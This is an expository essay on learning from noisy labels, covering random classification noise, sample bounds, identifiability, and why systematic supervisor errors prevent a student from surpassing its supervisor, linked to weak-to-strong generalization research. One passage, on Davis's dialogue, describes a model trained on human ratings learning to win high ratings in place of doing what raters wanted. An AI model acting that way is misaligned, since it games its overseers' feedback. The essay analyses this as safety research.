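# Recovering the truth from randomly wrong labels, and why it fails when a supervisor's errors are systematic

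## The claim about supervision and the case that seems to refute it

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or an email with the word "spam". Some of the labels will be wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines and failed sensors among the causes. The source of the labels is called the supervisor, whether it is a person, a crowd of raters or another model. The program that trains on the labels is called the student.

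A short argument suggests that a student trained only on its supervisor's labels could never become more accurate than the supervisor, but a well-established result in learning theory seems to show that it can.

### The claim

A label combines the correct answer with any error the supervisor made, and the student receives only the combination. If an appraiser values a house at $300,000, the house may be worth exactly that, or it may be worth $280,000 and the appraiser overshot by $20,000. The student cannot tell which from the valuation alone. Adding more houses does not help by itself, because different sets of true values, combined with different appraiser errors, could produce the same list of valuations.

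In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) state this for labels that are real numbers. Adding any function h to the true rule and subtracting the same h from the supervisor's errors leaves every label unchanged. They call the point elementary, then show that it matters for decisions. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, the same supervisors and the same student. In one world the student's mean squared error is 1 higher than that of the supervisor it learned from, and in the other it is 3 lower. The student's observations are the same in both worlds, however many inputs it sees. The labels therefore do not determine whether the student has improved on its supervisor, let alone on which inputs.

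The claim is that a student cannot tell from labels alone where its supervisor is wrong, so any gain over the supervisor must come from the student's inductive bias. Inductive bias means whatever makes a learner prefer some rules to others before or beyond the data. If the labels are equally consistent with the supervisor being right or wrong in a given case, and the student disagrees with the supervisor and is reliably correct to do so, then something other than the labels must explain the student's choice.

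Existing theory fits this. Li and Cai give two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the largest part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) likewise attribute the student's gains to its inability to fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere.

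### The apparent counterexample

Suppose a supervisor knows every correct answer but flips each label at random with probability one fifth, regardless of the input. About 80% of the labels are then correct, but a student trained on enough of them can be nearly 100% accurate.

Learning theorists call this kind of error random classification noise. Diochnos presents guarantees that hold at any noise rate below one half, so in principle a supervisor who is right 51% of the time is enough, though the student then needs far more labels.

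Nobody told this student which labels were right or wrong. Yet by comparing its final rule with the labels, we can identify, almost without error, which ones the coin flipped. The student seems to have learned from the labels alone where the supervisor was wrong. If the claim is true, an inductive bias also contributed, though it is not obvious where it entered.

A model can recover the truth from randomly wrong labels even when every input appears exactly once. If the supervisor labeled the same photograph a hundred times and about eighty of the labels were "cat", a majority vote would be enough to explain the recovery. An example in which no input is repeated rules out that explanation, because each input has only one label.

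### Thresholds on a line

Let the inputs be real numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100, each seen once. The *true rule* is the function that gives the correct label for every input (theorists also call it the concept). Here the rule is "positive above 50", so the correct label is positive for 63.2 and negative for 18.7.

The student is not told this. It has a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it can choose from, which in this example contains 101 rules: "positive above 0", "positive above 1", and so on up to "positive above 100". The student cannot learn a rule outside this class, such as "positive between 20 and 40", whatever labels it receives.

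*Realizability* is the assumption that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. It holds here because 50 is one of the 101 thresholds. If the true rule were "positive above 50.5", the assumption would fail, but the best available thresholds, 50 and 51, would each be wrong on only half a percent of inputs.

Restricting the class is the most familiar form of *inductive bias*. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show what happens without it, using a learner that predicts whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness. The learner memorizes the recorded answer for each papaya it has tasted and answers "not tasty" for all others. It makes no mistakes on its training data, but half of all papayas in the example are tasty, so it is wrong half the time on new ones. A student confined to thresholds cannot behave like this, because a label at 63.2 helps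 determine which threshold it picks, and therefore what it predicts at 64 and at 90.

The inductive bias can also be a preference among rules, which is subtler than a short list of them. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a student with the same hypothesis class and training procedure as its supervisor. The student can still beat the supervisor if the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it misses the signal, and with too many it learns the supervisor's noise. In between, many rules fit the labels perfectly, and the training procedure's inductive bias is to pick the one with the smallest coefficients.

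The standard way for the student to pick a rule from its class is *empirical risk minimization*, which means choosing the rule that contradicts the fewest training labels. If the student has 1,000 correct labels, "positive above 50" contradicts none of them and "positive above 53" contradicts about 30, so the student chooses 50. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that when the labels are correct and the class is finite and realizable, ln(N/δ)/ε labels are enough to keep the error at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of rules in the class. With 101 rules, 923 labels give the student at least a 99% chance of an error of 1% or less, which puts it within one step of the right threshold.

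The trouble begins when the labels are not all correct. Two supervisors will label the same kind of inputs for the same student:

- The *flipping supervisor* starts from the correct label and flips it with probability 0.2, independently for each input.
- The *shifted supervisor* labels by the rule "positive above 70". It is wrong on every input between 50 and 70 and right on all the others.

Both are 80% accurate. An auditor who checked 1,000 labels from each against the correct answers would count about 200 mistakes in both piles.

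A rule's *true error* is the share of inputs on which it gives the wrong answer. Its *disagreement rate* is the share of the supervisor's labels that it contradicts. The two match when every label is correct, but with either of these supervisors, the true rule, "positive above 50", has a true error of zero and a disagreement rate of 20%. The student can measure only the disagreement rate, because measuring true error requires labels known to be correct. Empirical risk minimization therefore searches for a rule with a low disagreement rate, which helps only if that rule also has a low true error.

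The shared figure of 80% does not determine whether that hope is justified for each supervisor. The class, the procedure and the accuracy of the labels are the same in both cases, which differ only in where the mistakes fall.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Most recent interest in students that outdo their supervisors comes from work on language models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The student was consistently more accurate than its weaker supervisor, a result they called *weak-to-strong generalization*.

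Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the strong model might have been expected to copy the weak model's errors, since it is trained to reproduce the weak model's labels. A forum post, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), argues that if the strong model can represent everything the weak model can, then with enough data it should simply learn to imitate it. The post also uses an analogy to show how the strong model might avoid this. Suppose someone who can only entertain grammatical sentences is learning from a textbook full of typos. Most typos are ungrammatical, so the reader cannot absorb them and learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the strong model already has good representations of the task from its earlier training, so the weak labels need only draw out what it knows. Both explanations depend on something the strong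 model had before it saw any of the weak model's labels, as the claim requires.

To measure the effect, Burns and colleagues also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels, as a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the weakly trained student covers. EleutherAI, a research group that has run similar experiments, writes it out as

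$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

In the threshold example, the supervisor scores 80% and the ceiling is 100%. A student that learned the rule "positive above 55" would score 95%, for a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matched its supervisor's score would have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, and nearly 80% after adding a term to the training objective that rewards confident predictions. They recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Anthropic reported in 2026 that two of its researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small open models after seven days of trying methods from earlier work, and that a team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. Researchers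 cannot tell from a high PGR where the improvement came from, and they need correct labels to compute it.

### Davis's question

The puzzle matters in practice because people train AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Raters make mistakes, and people disagree about how much those mistakes matter.

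Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) presents the dispute as a dialogue between Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe, and Simplicia, who is not convinced. Doomimir argues that because raters err, training will favour a model that works out what earns a high rating over one that does what the raters wanted. Simplicia finds this plausible "as philosophy", but she points to a 2017 experiment in which networks that classify handwritten digits still performed well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the right digit stayed slightly more common than the most common wrong one. If networks can tolerate that much error, she asks, why should biased human ratings not cause "a small performance reduction, rather than … death?"

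She gets no answer. The conversation moves on to whether training data can define goodness the way they define arithmetic, and then the doorbell rings.

It is a fair question, and her evidence is the apparent counterexample in another form. But she moves directly from noisy labels to biased ratings. A rater who occasionally hits the wrong button resembles the flipping supervisor, while one who always prefers the more confident of two answers, right or wrong, is closer to the shifted one. Burns and colleagues saw a similar difference in their data. They describe their weak models' errors as much harder to deal with than uniform noise because the errors depend on the input. They also warn that models may avoid imitating the supervisor more easily in these experiments than they will when the supervisors are human, since future models will probably be very good at predicting how humans behave.

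Anyone answering Simplicia has to start with the case that favours her, in which a student can learn a rule that is nearly always right from labels that are only 80% right. If the labels can't account for the improvement, they must explain what does. They must also predict which threshold the same student will choose under the shifted supervisor, using something other than accuracy, which is the same for both supervisors. Finally, their answer must hold for neural networks as well as for a choice among 101 thresholds, and the hypothesis classes of neural networks are so large that it is hard to say what they rule out.

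## How a learner recovers a rule from randomly flipped labels

The student can measure how often a rule contradicts its supervisor, but needs to know how often the rule is wrong. When the supervisor flips labels at random, a short formula relates the two rates. The formula comes from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), which introduced random classification noise. Diochnos gives the current textbook version.

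Angluin and Laird imagine a customs officer learning to recognize smugglers on sight. Thorough searches supply the labels, but occasionally a search misses a stash or turns up contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag. These mistakes occur independently for each traveller, with the same probability. The usual method at the time was to choose any rule that agreed with every example, but a single wrong label could leave no such rule.

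### Disagreement and true error

Let η (the Greek letter eta) stand for the noise rate, the probability that the supervisor flips a label. A rule can contradict a label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the supervisor left the correct label alone, or the rule is right and the supervisor flipped the label. The flip does not depend on the input, so the probabilities multiply:

$$\text{disagreement rate} = (1-\eta)\times\text{true error} + \eta\times(1-\text{true error})$$

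Collecting terms gives

$$\text{disagreement rate} = \eta + (1-2\eta)\times\text{true error}$$

In the threshold example, η is 0.2. The true rule, "positive above 50", contradicts 20% of the labels. "Positive above 55" has a true error of 5%, so it contradicts 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23% of the labels. "Positive above 60" contradicts 26%, and "positive above 70" contradicts 32%.

The noise raises the disagreement rate of every good rule and brings the rates closer together, but a rule with a lower true error than another still has a lower disagreement rate. So a student that could measure disagreement rates exactly would only have to pick the rule with the lowest one.

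The three-point gap between 50 and 55 comes from the inputs that lie between the two thresholds, about 50 out of every 1,000, because the two rules give different answers only on those inputs. All 50 are truly positive. The supervisor labels about 40 of them positive and 10 negative, so "positive above 55" contradicts 40 of these labels and "positive above 50" contradicts 10. On the other 950 inputs the rules agree, so every flipped label counts equally against both. The total difference is therefore 30 labels in 1,000, or three percentage points. The student can make this comparison without seeing any input twice or working out which individual labels are wrong.

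All this requires η to be below one half. At exactly one half, the labels are fair coin tosses and every rule contradicts half of them. Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that no learner could get a useful predictor from such labels. Above one half, the ranking reverses and the worst rule contradicts the fewest labels. Angluin and Laird note that these labels still carry information, but they would look the same if the opposite rule were true and the noise rate were 1 − η. If the supervisor were wrong 80% of the time, a learner choosing a threshold would settle on 0 or 100, the two worst thresholds, each wrong on half of all inputs.

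The true rule does not have to be in the hypothesis class, because the derivation does not assume that it is. If the truth is "positive above 50.5", the two nearest thresholds, 50 and 51, each contradict 20.3% of the labels, and every other threshold contradicts more. Diochnos stresses that the rule with the lowest disagreement rate is the best one available, whether or not it is perfect.

### How many labels are enough

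The formula applies to exact disagreement rates, but the student can only estimate them from a sample. With 1,000 labels, a rule whose true rate is 20% will typically show a rate between 19% and 21%, and occasionally one further off. Among 101 rules, a bad one might have a misleadingly low rate in the sample by chance.

Angluin and Laird proved that a large enough sample makes this unlikely. (They credit Shackelford and Volper with finding the same theorem independently.) In Diochnos's version, the class H is finite and contains the true rule. The rule that contradicts the fewest labels then has a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the number of labels m satisfies

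$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2\,\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}$$

where |H| is the number of rules. Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct". Servedio explains why it needs both hedges: the sample might be unrepresentative through bad luck, and some inputs are so rare that the student may never see them.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Call a rule bad if its true error is ε or more. By the ranking formula, a bad rule's disagreement rate exceeds the true rule's by at least ε(1 − 2η). In the example, with ε = 0.05, the gap is 3 percentage points.
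2. If every rule's measured rate is within half that gap of its exact rate, no bad rule can win. The true rule will measure below 21.5% and every bad rule above it.
3. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average can stray. For one rule, the probability of missing the exact rate by ξ or more is at most 2exp(−2mξ²). Setting ξ to half the gap makes this 2exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2).
4. The probability that at least one of the |H| measurements goes astray is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is known as a union bound. Requiring |H| times the expression in step 3 to be at most δ, and solving for m, gives the theorem.

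The winning rule may differ from the true one. In a particular sample, "positive above 51" might beat "positive above 50". This does little harm, because any rule that can win this way has a true error below ε.

For 101 thresholds with η = 0.2 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 18,500 labels. About 3,700 of them will be wrong, but with 95% confidence the student will still learn a rule that is more than 95% accurate.

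The size of the class matters little because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Placing a threshold at every hundredth of a unit would increase the number of rules about a hundredfold, but the bound would rise only to about 28,700. For infinite classes, theorists replace the logarithm with a quantity based on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of all thresholds on a line has dimension 1, because no threshold rule can call a smaller number positive and a larger one negative.

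The noise rate matters much more as it nears one half:

| Noise rate η | Disagreement of the true rule | Disagreement of a rule with 5% true error | Noise factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 1 | 6,600 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 23% | 2.8 | 18,500 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 41% | 25 | 166,000 |
| 0.49 | 49% | 49.1% | 2,500 | 16.6 million |

The factor is squared because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. The student therefore needs a hundred times as many labels to detect a gap one-tenth as wide.

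Random flips are an unusually mild kind of error. Diochnos contrasts them with malicious noise, in which an adversary is occasionally able to replace both an example's input and its label. If the adversary's share of the examples is ε/(1 + ε) or more, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε for every distribution of inputs. For a target error of 5%, that limit is slightly less than 5% of the examples. With random flips, a learner can reach the same target even when 20%, 40% or 49% of the labels are flipped.

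### The bound is loose

The theorem gives a sufficient number of labels, but thresholds can be learned from far fewer. Even with correct labels (the η = 0 row of the table), the theorem gives 6,600, while the formula from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives 153 for the same ε and δ. The noisy bound does not use the fact that one contradiction eliminates a rule when all the labels are correct.

The proof also asks for more examples than necessary when there is noise. It allows for each rule's measurement to go wrong separately, although a flipped label at 90 counts equally against "positive above 50" and "positive above 55" and cannot affect which of them fits the labels better. Angluin and Laird mention a sharper bound, due to Laird, that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

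*On Biased Random Walks, Corrupted Intervals, and Learning Under Adversarial Design* (Berend, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2020) uses a random walk to describe a student who can put the threshold anywhere on the line. The walk starts at the true threshold and moves right one labelled input at a time, going up for each correct label and down for each flipped one. Its height is how many more labels the student would contradict by moving its threshold that far than by leaving it at the true threshold, so the student chooses the lowest point. With η = 0.2, the walk goes up four times as often as it goes down, and by the paper's formula its last visit to the lowest point comes on average only 1.2 inputs from the start.

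The tail bound for the random walk shows that with 21 labelled inputs within 5 units on each side of the true threshold, the student's choice will also lie within 5 units of it with 95% confidence. A sample of about 700 labels would nearly always contain that many. The general bound is therefore too high by a factor of about 25 here, but it applies to any finite class and any distribution of inputs, whereas the random walk argument requires the rules to lie in order along a line.

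### Reading the noise rate off the labels

The bound contains η, which the student does not know. An upper limit on η would be enough if it were below one half, and Angluin and Laird found that a student who is not given such a limit can get one from the noisy labels.

If the true rule is in the class, its true error is zero and its disagreement rate is η, the lowest any rule can have. The lowest disagreement rate in the class is therefore an estimate of the noise rate. If a student's best threshold contradicts 20% of the labels in a large sample, the student can conclude that the supervisor flips about 20% of labels, even without any label known to be correct.

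The student needs an upper limit on η to decide how large a sample to take, but it can't estimate η without a sample. In Angluin and Laird's procedure, the student guesses the limit, trying 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, each time halving the remaining distance to one half. In each round it draws a fresh sample and measures how often each rule disagrees with the labels. It accepts the guess if the lowest disagreement rate falls below it by a safety margin. The margin starts at 1/8 and halves each round, which requires larger and larger samples.

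With 101 thresholds, η = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the first round takes 288 labels by Diochnos's formula. The lowest rate will be near 0.2, above the cut-off of 0.125, so the student moves on. The second round takes 1,241 labels and has a cut-off of 0.3125, which is above 0.2, so the guess of 3/8 passes.

Using 0.375 instead of 0.2 in the main bound raises the number of labels from 18,500 to about 106,000. Diochnos proves a result which implies that such an increase is at most a factor of sixteen whenever the procedure succeeds.

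Unlike the ranking, this estimate depends on realizability. Suppose the best rule in the class has a true error of 10% and η is 0.2. The lowest disagreement rate is then 26%, the same as a perfect rule would have if η were 0.26. The estimate also assumes that the errors are random. Under the shifted supervisor, "positive above 70" agrees with every label, so the student would estimate a noise rate of zero even though a fifth of its labels were wrong.

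### When the best rule is hard to find

So far the student has been able to try every rule, which is easy with 101 thresholds. Many natural classes contain far too many rules for this.

A *monotone conjunction* is a rule of the form "positive if the input has all of these features". For example, an email filter might flag a message only if it contains a link, a deadline and a request for a password. With 100 possible features there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, or about 10³⁰. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so about 162,000 labels are still enough at the same ε, δ and η. The difficulty is finding the rule that contradicts the fewest labels.

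Angluin and Laird proved that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof turns a puzzle about networks into a set of labelled examples. The puzzle, known as vertex cover, is to find the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. The translation works like this:

- Each of the n points becomes a feature.
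- Each point also becomes one positive example, which has every feature except that point's own.
- Each link becomes n + 1 copies of a negative example, which has every feature except those of the link's two ends.

A conjunction that leaves out both ends of a link wrongly accepts all n + 1 copies of that link's example. This is worse than including every feature, which makes only n mistakes. The best conjunction must therefore include at least one end of every link. Each feature it includes adds one mistake, on the positive example that lacks it, so the features in the conjunction with the fewest mistakes form the smallest cover.

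The student can still learn the rule without minimizing disagreements. Angluin and Laird give a fast method for a broader class of rules that includes conjunctions, and it tests conditions separately. To test one feature, the student takes all the inputs that lack it and finds the share that the supervisor labelled positive. If the feature is part of the true rule, all of those inputs are really negative, and only flips can make them look positive, so the share is about η. Otherwise it is η + (1 − 2η) times the fraction that are really positive, which is the ranking formula applied to these inputs.

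The student discards features whose share is clearly above η and keeps the rest. It can keep or discard a feature that nearly every input has, since that feature makes little difference to the predictions. The resulting rule may not be the one that contradicts the fewest labels, but with high probability its true error is small, and the student computes about 100 ratios instead of comparing 10³⁰ rules. Diochnos draws the same lesson, that the difficulty of finding the rule in a class that contradicts the fewest labels does not prove that the class is hard to learn.

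There may be no similar way around random label errors for another class, the *parity* rules. A parity rule labels a string of bits "positive" if an odd number of the bits at certain positions are ones. The student has to find those positions. This is easy with correct labels, because each labelled string gives a linear equation in the unknown positions and the student can solve the system by elimination.

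Random flips ruin the elimination because it works by adding equations together, which accumulates their errors. At η = 0.2, a label obtained by adding ten equations is wrong 49.7% of the time, which makes it almost worthless. The student cannot search by gradual improvement either. If the input bits are random, any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Every wrong rule therefore has a true error of 50% and disagrees with 50% of the noisy labels, while the true rule disagrees with only 20%. The student would recognize the right rule at once if it tried it, but a rule with one position wrong looks no better than a rule with fifty wrong.

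Enough randomly flipped labels determine the correct parity rule, because the sample bound covers parity rules like any other finite class. Diochnos (November 2026) describes learning parity rules efficiently from such labels as a central open problem. Most researchers believe the problem is computationally hard, and several cryptographic constructions depend on that hardness.

### When the student minimizes something else

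Partly because of this hardness, most practical learning algorithms minimize a *loss* instead of counting disagreements. They give each input a score, whose sign is the prediction and whose size is a kind of confidence, and the loss depends on this score. Many of these losses are convex. For a classifier that adds up weighted features, this means roughly that the total loss is shaped like a bowl, and the algorithm can find the bottom by going downhill. AdaBoost, which combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote, uses the loss e⁻ᶻ, where z is the score if the label is positive and minus the score if it is negative. A confident mistake therefore adds far more to the total loss than a hesitant one.

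The ranking guarantee does not carry over to these losses. Let φ(z) be the loss when the label is correct, so that φ(−z) is the loss when the supervisor has flipped it. The average loss on an input is

$$(1-\eta)\,\varphi(z)+\eta\,\varphi(-z) \;=\; (1-2\eta)\,\varphi(z)+\eta\,[\varphi(z)+\varphi(-z)]$$

If the loss counts disagreements, the square bracket always equals 1, because a rule disagrees with exactly one of a label and its opposite. The right-hand side is then the ranking formula. With AdaBoost's loss, the bracket equals 2 when the score is 0 and about 20 when the score is 3. The noise therefore penalizes confident scores, even correct ones, and this can change which rule comes out best.

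Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, show how badly this can go. They need only four examples, all of them truly positive. Each has two coordinates, and the classifier answers "positive" if a weighted sum of the two is above zero. For a small number γ, the examples are:

- one at (1, 0), which they call the large-margin example
- one at (γ, 5γ), the "puller"
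- two at (γ, −γ), the "penalizers"

Putting all the weight on the first coordinate classifies all four examples correctly. But three of them have tiny first coordinates, so giving them reasonably high scores this way would take a very large weight, and every flipped copy of the large-margin example would then add a huge loss. The total loss is lower if the learner keeps the first weight small and puts a large weight on the second coordinate, which gives the puller a good score. The penalizers then get slightly negative scores, which add little loss.

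With η = 0.2 and γ = 0.01, AdaBoost's loss is lowest at weights of about 0.7 and 7.2. Each penalizer then scores about −0.065, and the classifier gets half of the examples wrong. A student that counted disagreements would prefer the correct classifier, which contradicts 20% of the noisy labels, to this one, which contradicts 50%. More data would not help AdaBoost, because the calculation already uses the exact proportions of flipped and unflipped labels.

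Long and Servedio prove that for every loss in a broad convex family and every noise rate between zero and one half, there is a data set that causes this failure. Neither stopping training early nor setting a limit on the total weight in advance prevents it. They also ran experiments on 100 data sets with a similar design, using yes-or-no features and flipping 10% of the labels. AdaBoost's training error averaged 33%, and two variants, LogitBoost and MadaBoost, averaged 30% and 27%.

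These data sets were constructed to make learning fail, so the theorem does not imply that convex losses usually fail under random noise. It also does not apply to all boosting. Long and Servedio point to boosting algorithms that sort the data into separate bins instead of taking one weighted vote, and these provably tolerate random flips.

Researchers also disagree about the cause of the failure. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute it to the class of linear classifiers, not the loss or the algorithm. A richer class would remove the problem. If the student could choose a separate score for each of the four examples, AdaBoost's loss at η = 0.2 would be lowest when every score was about 0.69, and every prediction would be correct. But the problem would also disappear if the student kept the linear class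 and chose the classifier that disagreed with the fewest labels, so it seems fairer to attribute the failure to the combination of class and loss.

The richer class, which lets the student choose each score separately, works in this example because the student sees the same four inputs repeatedly, and about 80% of the labels for each input are correct. If every input appeared only once, a student with that much freedom could fit the flipped labels as easily as the correct ones.

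## The assumptions that make recovery possible

The student limited to threshold rules and the student free to choose each answer separately get the same labels, but only the first recovers the true rule. Recovery must therefore depend on more than the labels.

### A rival for every true rule

Let η(x) be the probability that the supervisor's label is wrong at a given input x. It may vary from input to input. The argument has four steps:

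1. The student sees only inputs and labels. Nobody tells it the true rule or where the supervisor errs.
2. If two worlds produce the same inputs and labels with the same probabilities, the student cannot tell them apart. A student that settles on the true rule 95% of the time in one world will settle on that same rule 95% of the time in the other, where it is false.
3. Every world has a rival of this kind. To construct it, pick any region of inputs, reverse the true rule there, and replace η(x) with 1 − η(x).
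4. So the student can recover the truth only if something excludes the rival in advance.

Step 3 is easy to check. Suppose the correct label at x is positive. The supervisor then answers "positive" with probability 1 − η(x). In the rival world the correct label is negative and the supervisor is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), so it again answers "positive" with probability 1 − η(x). (This is the yes-or-no counterpart of the shift by h that Li and Cai make for real-valued labels.)

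The flipping supervisor's labels are consistent with more than one true rule. Suppose the true rule is "positive above 50" and every label has a 20% chance of being wrong. Then 80% of the labels above 50 are positive, and 20% of those below 50 are. The proportions would be the same if the true rule were "positive above 70" and the supervisor were wrong 80% of the time between 50 and 70 and 20% of the time elsewhere. A student that minimizes disagreements with the labels will choose 50 in both cases. This is exactly right in the first case, but in the second it misclassifies every input between 50 and 70, a fifth of all inputs.

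The rival supervisor is plausible. People who label emails might recognize most spam but fall for one clever kind of phishing message four times out of five. If these were the only two possibilities, a few clean labels around 60 would show which was true, but the student has no clean labels.

Theorists use arguments like this to prove that some learning problems are impossible. Diochnos calls the technique the method of induced distributions, and uses it to derive the limit on malicious noise, where an adversary can replace inputs as well as labels. Suppose two rules disagree only on an input v, which makes up 5% of all inputs. Suppose also that the adversary controls one example in every 21, and always replaces it with v and the wrong label. On average, one of the other 20 examples is v with the correct label. The student therefore sees v equally often with each label, whichever rule is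 true, and no number of examples can distinguish the two rules.

### What excludes the rival

Statisticians call a problem *identifiable* if no two admissible true rules could produce the same distribution of labels. The usual way to ensure this is to assume that η(x), the probability that the supervisor mislabels input x, is below one half everywhere. With two possible labels, a rival rule could produce the same distribution only if its noise rate were 1 − η(x) wherever it disagreed with the true rule. That rate is above one half, so the assumption excludes the rival. The correct label for each input is then the one the supervisor is more likely to give. This holds however complicated the true rule is, so it doesn't require assuming a hypothesis class.

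With more than two possible labels, the truth can be recovered even if the supervisor is wrong most of the time. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that the truth is identifiable exactly when the correct label is more likely than any single wrong one at every input. With ten labels and evenly spread errors, any error rate below 90% meets this condition. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with such noise, and its accuracy held up until about 90% of the labels were wrong, then collapsed. The digit experiment that Simplicia cites had twenty noisy labels for every correct one and still met the condition.

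Limiting the class of rules does not entirely remove the need to limit the noise. Any two rules in the class disagree on some region, so reversing one of them there produces the other. A matching change in η(x) on that region keeps the distribution of observed labels the same. If the noise could be anything, we could not use the labels to tell even two rules apart.

But a weaker assumption about the noise can be enough, depending on the class of rules. Suppose the student knows that the noise rate is the same everywhere, but not that it is below one half. The only other explanation for the labels is then the one Angluin and Laird noted, the opposite rule with a noise rate of 1 − η. The student can exclude it here because the opposite of "positive above 50" is "positive below 50", which is not one of the 101 thresholds. So if 80% of the labels above 50 are negative and 80% of those below it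 are positive, the student can work out that the supervisor is wrong 80% of the time and that the true threshold is 50.

An overall accuracy figure assumes less in another way, because it limits the number of errors but not their location. Suppose the student knows only that the supervisor is right at least 80% of the time. Two rules that each contradict at most 20% of the labels can differ from each other on at most 40% of inputs. With random input bits, any two parity rules differ on half of all inputs, so only one parity rule can fit, wherever the errors fall. (Finding it may still be very hard.)

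Requiring the labels to be at least 80% right excludes the flipping supervisor's rival, under which only 68% would be right. The requirement does not help with the shifted supervisor, because thresholds can be much closer together, and "positive above 50" and "positive above 70" both meet it.

### When an input has no single correct label

A noise rate below one half is enough for recovery if each input has one correct label, but sometimes an input doesn't. For example, two emails might have the same recorded features although only one of them is spam. The best a student can do then is predict the more common answer for emails with those features.

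Suppose the supervisor never marks a legitimate email as spam but misses a quarter of the spam, whatever its features. If 60% of the emails with certain features are spam, the supervisor marks 45% of them as spam. The labels would look the same if only 45% of those emails were spam and the supervisor made no mistakes. They would also look the same across all combinations of features if every true share of spam were three quarters as large and the supervisor made no mistakes. The best prediction for those emails is "spam" if 60% of them are spam and "not spam" if 45% are, even though no error rate exceeds 25% in either case.

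*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes the problem as "fundamentally unidentifiable" without further assumptions, even when the errors depend only on the true label. Knowing what share of all emails is spam would not generally solve it either, according to *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023).

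If the supervisor's errors can also depend on the input, no learner can guarantee an error less than ρ/16 above the best possible, however many labels it has. Im and Grigas (2023) prove this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, where ρ is an upper limit, at any input, on the sum of the rates at which the supervisor flips positives and negatives. With ρ = 0.4, the gap is 2.5 percentage points. Their proof uses a single input whose true label is uncertain. In one case, the input is truly positive 62.5% of the time and the supervisor flips a fifth of the positives, while in the other it is positive 37.5% of the time and the supervisor flips a fifth of the negatives. Half of the labels are positive in both cases, so the learner can't use them to tell which case it is in.

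Assumptions about either the noise or the class can again exclude a rival. Zhu and colleagues prove that the labels identify the best prediction for every true mix of answers only if the supervisor is equally likely to flip a positive or a negative at each input, with both probabilities below one half.

The alternative is to assume a shape for the true probabilities. A *logistic* model assumes that the chance of spam follows an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the evidence for spam increases. If the share of emails marked as spam levels off at 75%, the student can infer that the supervisor misses a quarter of the spam. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) notes that the error rates are identifiable under this model but not without it. It also warns that the estimated error rates can change a great deal if the true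 curve deviates even slightly from the assumed shape.

### From a distribution to a sample

Identifiability is a property of the exact distribution of labels, which no student has. In the simpler case, with one correct label per input and η = 0.2 everywhere, the probability that the supervisor labels 63.2 positive would determine the correct answer. But the student has only one label for 63.2, and a fifth of such labels are wrong.

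A lookup table, which memorizes labels as the papaya learner did, is wrong on about 20% of the inputs it has stored and has learned nothing about other inputs. A *nearest-neighbour* student can also label new inputs by copying the label of the closest input it has seen. It is still wrong about 20% of the time, because it copies a single label, and a fifth of the labels are wrong.

More data does not help the nearest-neighbour student. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give an example in which the correct label is always positive and 10% of labels are flipped. The student disagrees with about 18% of new labels at any sample size, while the true rule disagrees with 10%. By the ranking formula, the student's true error is 10%, the same as the noise rate, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

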